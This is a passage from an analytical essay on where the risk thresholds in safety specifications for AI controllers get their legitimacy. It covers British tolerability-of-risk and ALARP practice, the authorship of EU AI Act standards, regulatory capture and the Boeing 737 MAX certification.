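It fails on all four counts. The ventilator patient can't tell that there was a value to choose. Ofgem's decision is public, but she has no reason to look for it.

Now suppose the same controller, with the same proof, comes with this certificate instead:

> In our model of the grid, this controller lets the frequency fall below 49.2 hertz no more than once in 23 years. The figure comes from NESO's Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025, which Ofgem approved on 28 May 2026. Its known gaps are that it counts drops in frequency but not the people they hurt, and that NESO and Ofgem did not adopt it as a limit for AI controllers.

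The patient now knows who chose the figure and which regulator to write to. She can look up Ofgem's decision to learn about the savings, the divided consultation and the earlier refusal, so the certificate doesn't have to repeat them.

However, the second certificate passes the test only for the original figure. The company made a separate choice when it turned NESO's forecast into a limit for an AI controller, and complaining to Ofgem about the frequency plan won't change that choice. The certificate should also name whoever at the company made it, give their reasons and the other limits they considered, and explain how to object. This would add a few lines to a document that already relies on a long proof.

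Naming a standard also achieves little if people can't read it. European harmonised standards, which companies use to show that they comply with EU law, are typically behind paywalls. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* examines the Public.Resource.Org ruling of 5 March 2024, in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. Even a free standard may be too technical for most of the people it affects. Laux and colleagues therefore think the public will often need independent intermediaries to check AI systems on its behalf. They worry the auditors in the Commission's proposal would not be independent enough, since developers could choose their auditor and would pay its fees.

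A fuller certificate may also make people trust the controller less. When the UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. But a patient who trusts the controller less after learning that its limit ignores injuries may then be trusting it the right amount, even though a developer might see the loss of trust as a reason to keep quiet.

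The test detects only concealment, so a limit that is far too lax can pass it. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what counts as safe, and that people have to deliberate about how developers build a system and where they use it. Beyond disclosure, they want developers to set up channels through which the people affected can give feedback. For the patient, an address for complaints is therefore enough only if someone who can change the limit has to answer her.

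## The middle view: existing standards as a minimum, open to revision

The ventilator patient's complaint can change how safe the grid controller must be only if "once in 23 years" is open to revision. On the middle view, an existing standard is a minimum. An AI system must be at least that safe, and where its case differs from the one the standard was written for, somebody with authority must reconsider the value question.

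Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this view when they ask both for standards "at least as strict" as those in other industries and for collective deliberation. These requests fit together if existing standards set the minimum and people deliberate about whether to ask for more. Their paper also gives a good reason to keep revising standards. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. If builders had kept accepting the 1870s rate, people would still be dying on bridges that engineers knew how to make safe.

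The middle view relies less on the existing standard than the strong view does. If firms influenced a limit in their favour, or the public has since come to want a stricter one, a regulator can still require more. But a minimum standard doesn't help much if it measures the wrong thing, such as drops in frequency instead of the harm they cause people.

Britain has regulated industrial risk in roughly this way for nearly forty years.

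### Tolerable is not the same as acceptable

In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. He thought the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation, and he asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, invited comments on it, and published them all. A second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, also examined the document, and HSE revised it afterward, in 1992.

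HSE held that the people who bear a risk should have a say in the final judgement, though many experts had thought such matters too difficult for the public. It left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

The document distinguishes accepting a risk from tolerating it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when they can. So a developer who copies a tolerability limit into a specification and calls the result "acceptable" has changed what the limit means.

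HSE divides risks into three regions. At the top are risks so high that no benefit would normally justify them. At the bottom are "broadly acceptable" risks, for which regulators don't usually demand further action. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's main figures for an individual's risk of death are these:

| Risk of death per year | What it marks | Where it comes from |
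|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for a member of the public near a large plant | Ten times stricter than the workers' limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | The Hinkley Point inquiry |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable region | Similar to the risk of electrocution at home |

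The third figure shows that a minimum can stay in place while someone reopens the question for a new case. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in every industry, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because their designers could broadly achieve it. Existing stations didn't automatically have to meet it.

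HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains why the framework combines several principles. One is that everyone has a right to some minimum protection, but on its own this can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at enormous cost. Another is that safety measures should be worth their cost, but a pure cost-benefit test sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. A third is that operators should use the best available technology, but taken literally this would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines factory. The framework relies mainly on rights for the highest risks and on costs and benefits for lower ones, and it uses good technical practice throughout.

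### How much safety an operator has to buy

ALARP rests on the phrase "reasonably practicable", which the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the court told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner may refuse a safety measure only if this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

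HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant will run for 25 years, and each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE uses 2003 values of £1,336,800 for a death, £207,200 for a permanent injury, £20,500 for a serious one and £300 for a slight one. The total harm from one explosion is then about £37.1 million, and the benefit of removing the risk altogether is:

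25 × 1/100,000 × £37.1 million ≈ £9,300

An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the company stop there. Under ALARP, it has to multiply the benefit by a "disproportion factor", which rises with the risk. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

A £60,000 blast-proof vessel that removed the risk would cost about six and a half times the benefit. The company would have to buy it if the factor were 10 but not if it were 5, although the engineering is the same in both cases. HSE noted in 1992 that the courts had never fixed precise factors, and that neither regulators nor companies wanted them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. Anyone who adopts ALARP therefore still has to choose a factor, as well as a price for a death.

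According to HSE, a company can't use this calculation to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

### Why large accidents need a separate limit

Limits on individual risk don't always guard against disasters. HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant, in a zone where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone who shops there for an hour a week faces well under a hundredth of that risk. But the shop is full of people all day, so one bad accident could kill many of them.

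A limit on average deaths can miss disasters too. Suppose one plant kills one person every ten years, and another kills 1,000 people once every 10,000 years. Both average 0.1 deaths a year. Many people would regard the second as worse, because a huge accident can also make land unusable, overwhelm emergency services and disrupt political life.

A societal risk curve limits accidents of each size separately. In the early 1990s, a British advisory committee drew one for the transport of dangerous substances. It started from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames whose risks had been debated in Parliament and which ministers had judged just tolerable after safety improvements. The committee let accidents that kill 500 or more people happen no more than once in 5,000 years, and it drew the rest of the line so that accidents ten times as deadly had to be ten times as rare. If F(N) is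 the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, the line is:

F(N) ≤ 0.1 / N

If we extend this line down to single deaths, both plants above just pass. The committee made no special allowance for people's aversion to large accidents. If it had divided by N² instead, the second plant would pass only if its accident happened no more than once in ten million years. The choice of steepness is therefore a value judgement.

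Even the gentler line restricts large accidents more than a limit on average deaths would. Suppose no accident can kill more than 1,000 people. A plant exactly on the line for every size of accident causes about 0.75 deaths a year on average. If the regulator limited only the average, at 0.75, a plant with no other fatal accidents could have one that kills 1,000 people about once in 1,300 years. The line allows such an accident only once in 10,000 years.

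A developer who wants to adopt the British curve will find more than one. In 2001, HSE proposed that accidents killing 50 or more people at a single major site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The earlier line is ten times more lenient, allowing such accidents once in 500 years, although HSE also based the 2001 figure on Canvey Island. HSE adds that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. A nationwide AI controller is also very different from a chemical works, so by HSE's own reasoning someone would have to reconsider the limit.

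### Who decides that a case is different?

The company that builds the grid controller will want to say that it resembles the present control room, because a new inquiry takes time and money. Opponents will be able to find something new about almost any AI system. If the company decides whether an inquiry is needed, the minimum will probably become the whole standard. But the developer gains little from having a standard to start with if any objection is enough to force an inquiry.

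HSE says it should review earlier decisions when knowledge, technology or public concern changes. Public concern alone can be enough. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Such activities had a low historic death rate, and regulators normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous work. But ministers asked for a consultation, the public supported stricter controls, and a licensing scheme began in 1996.

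This is encouraging for people who worry that a number will end the debate, but the debate began only after four deaths. A flaw in a grid controller could harm far more people before anyone reopened the question. The best reply is to agree before deployment on what would trigger a review, and let the regulator apply those triggers. A review could, for example, be compulsory if the AI could cause larger accidents than the old system or put different people at risk. The regulator would still need judgement to apply these tests, but it would have to justify its answers to narrower questions than whether AI is "different".

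A review can also loosen standards. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear sector has come to apply the tolerability framework too cautiously. It cites a target that limits the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The government plans to have an expert panel define the framework's terms for the sector and to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, but it isn't reviewing the framework itself or the legal dose limits.

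The review that prompted these plans, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), also recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. This might give the standard a clearer democratic mandate, but it would also put the decision closer to ministers who want power stations built quickly. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some of the promised clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late.

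The middle view means little if an AI developer can relax the minimum standards on its own. If a standard is too strict, a public body should say so and change it openly, and the developer can then update the specification.

### Does the floor become a ceiling?

British workers are generally much safer than the limits require. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000, and HSE says that the limits "rarely bite". The comparison slightly overstates the margin, because it uses an industry-wide average while the limit is meant for the most exposed people. Roofworkers, for example, face much higher risks than the average. Still, it is good evidence that a regulator can set a limit without every company letting its risks rise towards it.

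ALARP is probably part of the reason, because a company that meets the limit still has to look for improvements. A pass-or-fail rule has no such requirement. *Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes one such rule for siting British nuclear plants, which compares the surrounding population with fixed benchmarks. Developers can tell whether a site passes, but the test gives them no reason to choose one with even fewer people nearby.

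The United States has considered moving its radiation rules in this direction. An article that Shanahan reposted as *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard* describes a draft that would replace the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with hard limits. *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, by the commentator Alex Epstein, says the regulator's proposal would let operators weigh reductions below the limit against their cost. The difference is important because hard limits alone would not require operators to consider reducing doses any further once they met the limit.

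GS AI may make this problem worse. Human operators often keep a margin because they aren't sure how close they are to the limit. A developer with a good world model and a verifier can calculate how close she is. If she then searches for the cheapest controller that passes, she will tend to find one that keeps as little reserve power as the specification allows. So although companies in Britain have stayed well within the limits, optimised AI systems may not, unless the developer also has a duty to do better than the minimum.

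### Can a verifier check a duty to do better?

It can check part of one. Suppose the developer lists every safety measure that she considered and left out. For each measure *a*, the verifier could check that:

Cost(*a*) > D × Benefit(*a*)

D is the disproportion factor, and the world model provides the reduction in risk used to calculate the benefit. If someone has also supplied the costs, the money values and D, the rest is arithmetic.

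However, the verifier can't prove that the list is complete. A supplier might start selling a cheaper battery next month, and the developer might then have to buy it even though her old proof contained no mistake. The inputs may also be wrong. HSE warns that regulators partly depend on companies for cost estimates, which the companies may exaggerate. A cost-benefit analysis also isn't a complete ALARP case on its own, and vague legal terms are generally difficult to turn into formulas.

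A sensible reply is to divide the work between the verifier and the regulator. The verifier can prove that the controller meets the hard limit and can check the listed alternatives, while the regulator sets D, asks what is missing from the list and gives the certificate an expiry date. British nuclear regulation already does something similar. Operators who want to run a reactor beyond an agreed period must compare it with modern standards. If it falls short, they must justify keeping it open and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable, or close it.

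Such a duty may be easier to apply to software than to reactors. HSE found it hard to cost a safety improvement because this meant comparing two complete designs, and the details of the second might not exist until somebody had partly built it. The developer of a grid controller can produce a second, safer version and run both through the same world model before either one controls a power station. She might show the regulator one controller that lets the frequency fall below 49.2 hertz once in 23 years, and another that does so once in 40 years but costs £5 million a year more. The regulator would then have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the money, and explain that decision to the ventilator patient.

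## Whether industry authorship undermines a standard's authority

When the ventilator patient asks who wrote the standard, the regulator may have to say that engineers employed by the regulated companies did. Such engineers write many technical standards on committees of private organisations, and nobody elected them. This looks like a serious problem for the strong view, which requires that the people who set a standard had the authority to make the decisions in it. How serious it is depends on what the engineers decided and what a public body then did with their text.

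### From a committee to the law

The two main international standards bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national bodies, such as Britain's BSI, so a company can't join directly. It joins a national body, usually for a fee, and puts its engineers forward as experts. These experts draft the standard in an international working group, where they speak for themselves rather than for their country. A "mirror committee" in each national body decides how the country will vote.

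A draft needs consensus, which for ISO means that no important group keeps opposing it on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. National bodies then vote on the final text. At ISO and IEC, two-thirds of the countries taking part in the work have to vote in favour, and the text fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

Europe's parallel bodies, CEN and CENELEC, give more weight to the votes of larger countries. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that 35% of CEN's standards are direct adoptions from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's come from IEC. So an international committee has usually written an electrical standard before a European committee considers it.

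All of these standards are voluntary until a public authority gives them legal force. In the European Union, legislation on product safety has since 1985 contained only "essential requirements", with the technical detail left to harmonised standards. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how such a standard comes about:

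1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request.
2. Their experts write a draft, while Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and its own request.
6. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means that a company that follows the standard counts as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company may prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra work and legal risk. Member states and the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

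The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out that anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry without joining a standards body. But they first have to know that the draft exists, and by then the experts have usually settled its structure.

The United States reaches a similar result by different means. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. Under Circular A-119, the White House budget office's guidance on the Act, a consensus body should be open, balance its members' interests and hear appeals, and agencies must report when they use a government-only standard instead. An agency usually makes a private standard binding by citing it in a regulation,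 and the public can comment on the regulation first.

When American courts decide whether a company was negligent, they may also consult standards that no agency has cited, but they don't have to accept an industry's own idea of what is careful enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court found the tug at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a court could find a grid company careless even if every other grid company ran the same risk.

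### What the European courts decided

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as a dispute over crushed stone that an Irish builder had used under the floors of a youth centre, where it swelled and damaged the building. The contract relied on the Irish version of a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret such a standard. The court held that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it.

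The Court relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's control over the process, which includes a duty of "detailed monitoring". This reasoning gives the engineers no mandate of their own. Any authority their text has comes from the law it implements and the public body that supervises it, so it is weaker wherever the supervision is weak.

In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, the 2024 ruling on disclosure, two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court reasoned that people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

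The ruling covers finished standards. In an April 2026 letter headed *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that a draft has no legal effects until the Official Journal cites it, and that the Commission must refuse to release preparatory documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. So the patient has a right to see a cited standard but may never learn who argued for a stricter version or why they lost.

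### Who sits on the committees

The best-studied case is JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. It publishes no list of members, and its code of conduct forbids participants to name each other without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they took part or whose colleagues said they did.

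Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together making up 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The group has an interest in finding corporate dominance, but it published its method and admitted that its list is incomplete. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the number at more than 300. The sample therefore covers about 70% of the committee at most, and perhaps less than half. Consultants may well be overrepresented because they look for clients on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to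 advertise their role.

A JTC 21 task group, however, sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission gives neither the number of replies nor a definition of "independents".

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants count as independents instead of industry, the corporate share in the campaigners' own sample falls from 55% to 38%. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on who the consultants work for, which they don't have to declare. The Commission can't resolve this from its own records, because the committee's online platform shows it which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

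The national mirror committees may matter more than JTC 21's own membership, because national bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found from published membership lists that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees for AI. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society, and the Dutch committee had more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses each have an organisation that has a right to take part at European level and receives some EU funding but can't vote.

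A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries agreeing with each other before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". This is a single anecdote, although a former consumer representative told the group about similar cases. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders are supposed to present the position their national committee has agreed.

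*Who shapes Web standards?* (2025), an academic study of the W3C, a consortium that writes standards for the web, suggests that such concentration isn't peculiar to AI. In the groups open only to W3C members, half of all representatives came from just 20 of 397 organisations. Each organisation has one vote, so the largest ones can't outvote the rest, but their extra representatives can follow more of the work and make a position look more popular than it is. The study acknowledges that headcounts miss other kinds of influence, such as who edits the text.

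### A definition of risk that failed review

None of these figures shows that industry authors made a standard worse. Showing that requires reading the standard's text, and the clearest example concerns the meaning of "risk".

A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems. When JTC 21 needed a quality management standard for the AI Act, some members wanted to adopt this one, which would have saved work for companies that already used it. But the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 is about risks to the organisation. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

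A developer could easily have inherited this definition of harm. Suppose the company behind the grid controller had written its specification around risk to the organisation. A blackout would count as harm because of the fines and lost revenue. The ventilator patient would matter only to the extent that her family might sue. The verifier could then give a correct proof that this risk was low.

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act, so the committee went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from it elsewhere. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute over the standard delayed the work by more than a year.

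Critics and defenders of industry authorship can both cite this episode. The definition had gone through an international committee unchallenged, according to the same expert, which supports the critics' view that consensus among people with similar interests doesn't protect anyone else. But a public body then caught the problem and had the power to insist on a change. The same Microsoft employee also edited the European project, which suggests that the rules an author works under can matter more than the author's employer.

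### One standard published, the rest late

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI Act's standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published and the rest as still in development.

The published standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that companies that follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. They still have to show in some other way that they comply with the articles on risk management, data, accuracy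 and human oversight.

Lawmakers postponed the law, giving the late standards as one reason. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts apply from 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing.

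The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the delay would allow standards and guidance to be ready before companies needed them, and denied that the EU was backing down. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only bought time. Critics raised a more specific objection while the change was still a proposal. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, on a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027. Such a system could stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its developer substantially changes it. The final text keeps a rule of this kind but treats systems meant for public authorities separately.

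The delay is relevant to the standard's authority because it shows how much lawmakers depend on the committee. Parliament and the member states had passed a law but judged that companies couldn't reasonably follow it until private bodies had filled in the details. When those bodies were late, the elected institutions changed the law's timetable.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. According to the University of Birmingham, Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw think it should do so for digital products wherever a standard raises serious political disagreement. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

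### The defence of industry authorship

Companies employ many of the people who know how the technology fails. A committee without them might write rules that are impossible to follow, or that miss the most dangerous faults. The European Commission makes this point when it rejects applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21. Those rules would exclude anyone whose employer sells AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its expertise.

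Consensus rules also make it hard for one company to write a standard in its own favour, because its competitors take part and will notice a requirement that only its product can meet. The rules protect companies from each other better than they protect the public, since competitors often want the same thing. Every supplier of grid controllers would save money if the limit on frequency drops were looser, so none of them has much reason to object to a loose one.

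The public therefore relies more on outside review, which has a fairly good record. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials read all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the standards get a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

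However, review works best when the law gives the reviewer something to compare the standard with. The Commission could reject ISO's idea of risk because the AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's demand for "acceptable" risk offers no such test. If a committee allowed one harmful failure every thousand years, or every ten, an official could not use that word to show that the number was wrong. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard fits the law.

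Some risk levels were not set by a committee like JTC 21. A government inquiry led to Britain's benchmark for people living near new nuclear stations, and US regulators put the rules on aircraft system failures through public rulemaking. NESO proposed the plan behind the "once in 23 years" figure, but Ofgem approved it. Complaints about JTC 21 therefore don't apply to these numbers. They may have other faults; for example, industry may have influenced the regulator.

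### Fixing a method or fixing a risk level

Industry authorship is more worrying when a standard sets how often something may go wrong than when it sets a method, such as how to measure the grid's frequency or test a battery. Outsiders can check whether a method works by trying it, but engineers have no special right to decide how many blackouts people should put up with.

Most of the AI Act's standards seem likely to cover methods. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than outcomes, which he said can make an outcome harder to enforce. A company might follow every required step for finding bias in its data and still sell a biased system. The AI Act's standards may therefore contain little that GS AI can inherit. EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality, so a developer who wants a risk threshold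 will probably have to find one elsewhere.

Committees sometimes recognise the limits of their role. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport explains why his working group didn't standardise a rule on when developers may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Act allows this only if it is "strictly necessary" and meets other conditions. The group lacked specific knowledge and earlier work to build on, and Davenport asks how anyone would standardise such a phrase. Without a standard, each developer decides, which is the outcome Laux and colleagues warned of. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also doesn't expect the Act or its standards to resolve the hard political questions the Act raises.

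A method can also change a risk level without mentioning it. Suppose that the law forbids drops below 49.2 hertz, and a committee decides that meters should report the average frequency over ten seconds. The frequency falls to 49.0 for two seconds and stays at 49.9 for the other eight. The meter reports:

(2 × 49.0 + 8 × 49.9) / 10 = 49.72 hertz

The drop no longer appears in the record. There might be a good technical reason for averaging, such as electrical noise, and the committee might not have intended to loosen the limit. But a developer who copies both the legal limit and this way of measuring it gets a weaker limit than the public body chose. ISO/IEC 42001 is similar, since it is a standard about management methods that also included a definition of risk.

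The premise about authority is therefore fairly secure for thresholds that a public body chose or examined itself, and for methods that don't change those thresholds. It is weak where the law only uses a word such as "acceptable" and leaves a committee to choose the number. An industry majority on the committee makes this weakness worse, but it would remain even if half the members came from universities, because academics aren't elected either.

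### What would settle the point

For a single threshold, the important evidence is whether someone with a public mandate considered the number itself and could have chosen another. Ofgem's refusal and later approval are good evidence of this. For a number that came from a committee, an investigator would need the earlier drafts, the comments that led to changes, and a list of participants that identifies the consultants' clients. If the committee loosened the limit at the companies' request, and the regulator checked only that the text was clear and consistent with a vague law, the premise fails for that standard.

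Researchers could use EN 18286 to test the broader claim that industry authors write weaker rules. The Commission has to disclose the standard on request because the Official Journal has cited it, so researchers can compare it with ISO/IEC 42001. Wherever the European text protects people better, they could ask who proposed the change. If it was usually the Commission or civil society, the companies' engineers had left gaps that others needed to fill. If the engineers often proposed such changes themselves, their number on the committee matters less. The working group's minutes probably show who proposed each change, but CEN and CENELEC still keep them confidential.

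## Whether regulatory capture carries over into the specification

A regulator with a clear public mandate can still set a limit that suits the companies it regulates. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator is steered towards its industry's interests and away from the public's. If electricity companies had captured Ofgem and talked it into "once in 23 years", the developer of the grid controller would copy a limit that favours those companies into her specification, and the verifier would enforce it.

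### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971, when he argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. A state can keep new competitors out, for example by licensing an occupation, so established firms have a reason to ask for rules. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit him with undermining the belief that regulation exists only to serve the public, though his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

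Stigler told researchers to find out who gains from a rule and infer that the rule was meant to benefit them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture much too easy to find, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. They also object to how scholars have used a letter they have quoted for decades. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. The letter records only what Olney expected, so it doesn't show what the commission did.

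Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone could prove the claim wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss say that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could enter the US market, comes closest to meeting it, and that the proof is incomplete even there. So a standard may be captured even if capture can't be proven under this definition.

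Industries can influence a regulator through money, such as campaign donations or the prospect of a well-paid job, and through information, since a regulator often has to rely on a company's own figures. The hardest influence to detect is what Carpenter and Moss call "cultural capture", in which officials who deal with the same firms for years may start to think like them without noticing. For a safety specification, money may be the least worrying of the three. A donor who wants a looser threshold has to get a visible number changed, but a company that controls the information can change the assumptions behind that number instead.

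Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX was certified

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test case because investigators obtained many of the company's internal records. The plane is an updated 737, a design that US regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat differently on the wing, which tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing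 meets the air.

On 29 October 2018, one of these sensors gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had certified the plane in March 2017 but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives. Most aviation authorities delegate some checks. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concludes that delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator supervises it properly. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing was short of specialists,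 and some of its engineers knew little about key parts of the plane.

Much of what is known about Boeing's conduct comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that he told the FAA. When Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

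In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

### Four seconds

Under aviation rules, the manufacturer first classes each fault by how bad its effects would be, and worse faults have to be rarer. The manufacturer can therefore get a looser risk limit by classing a fault as less severe, without asking anyone to change the rules.

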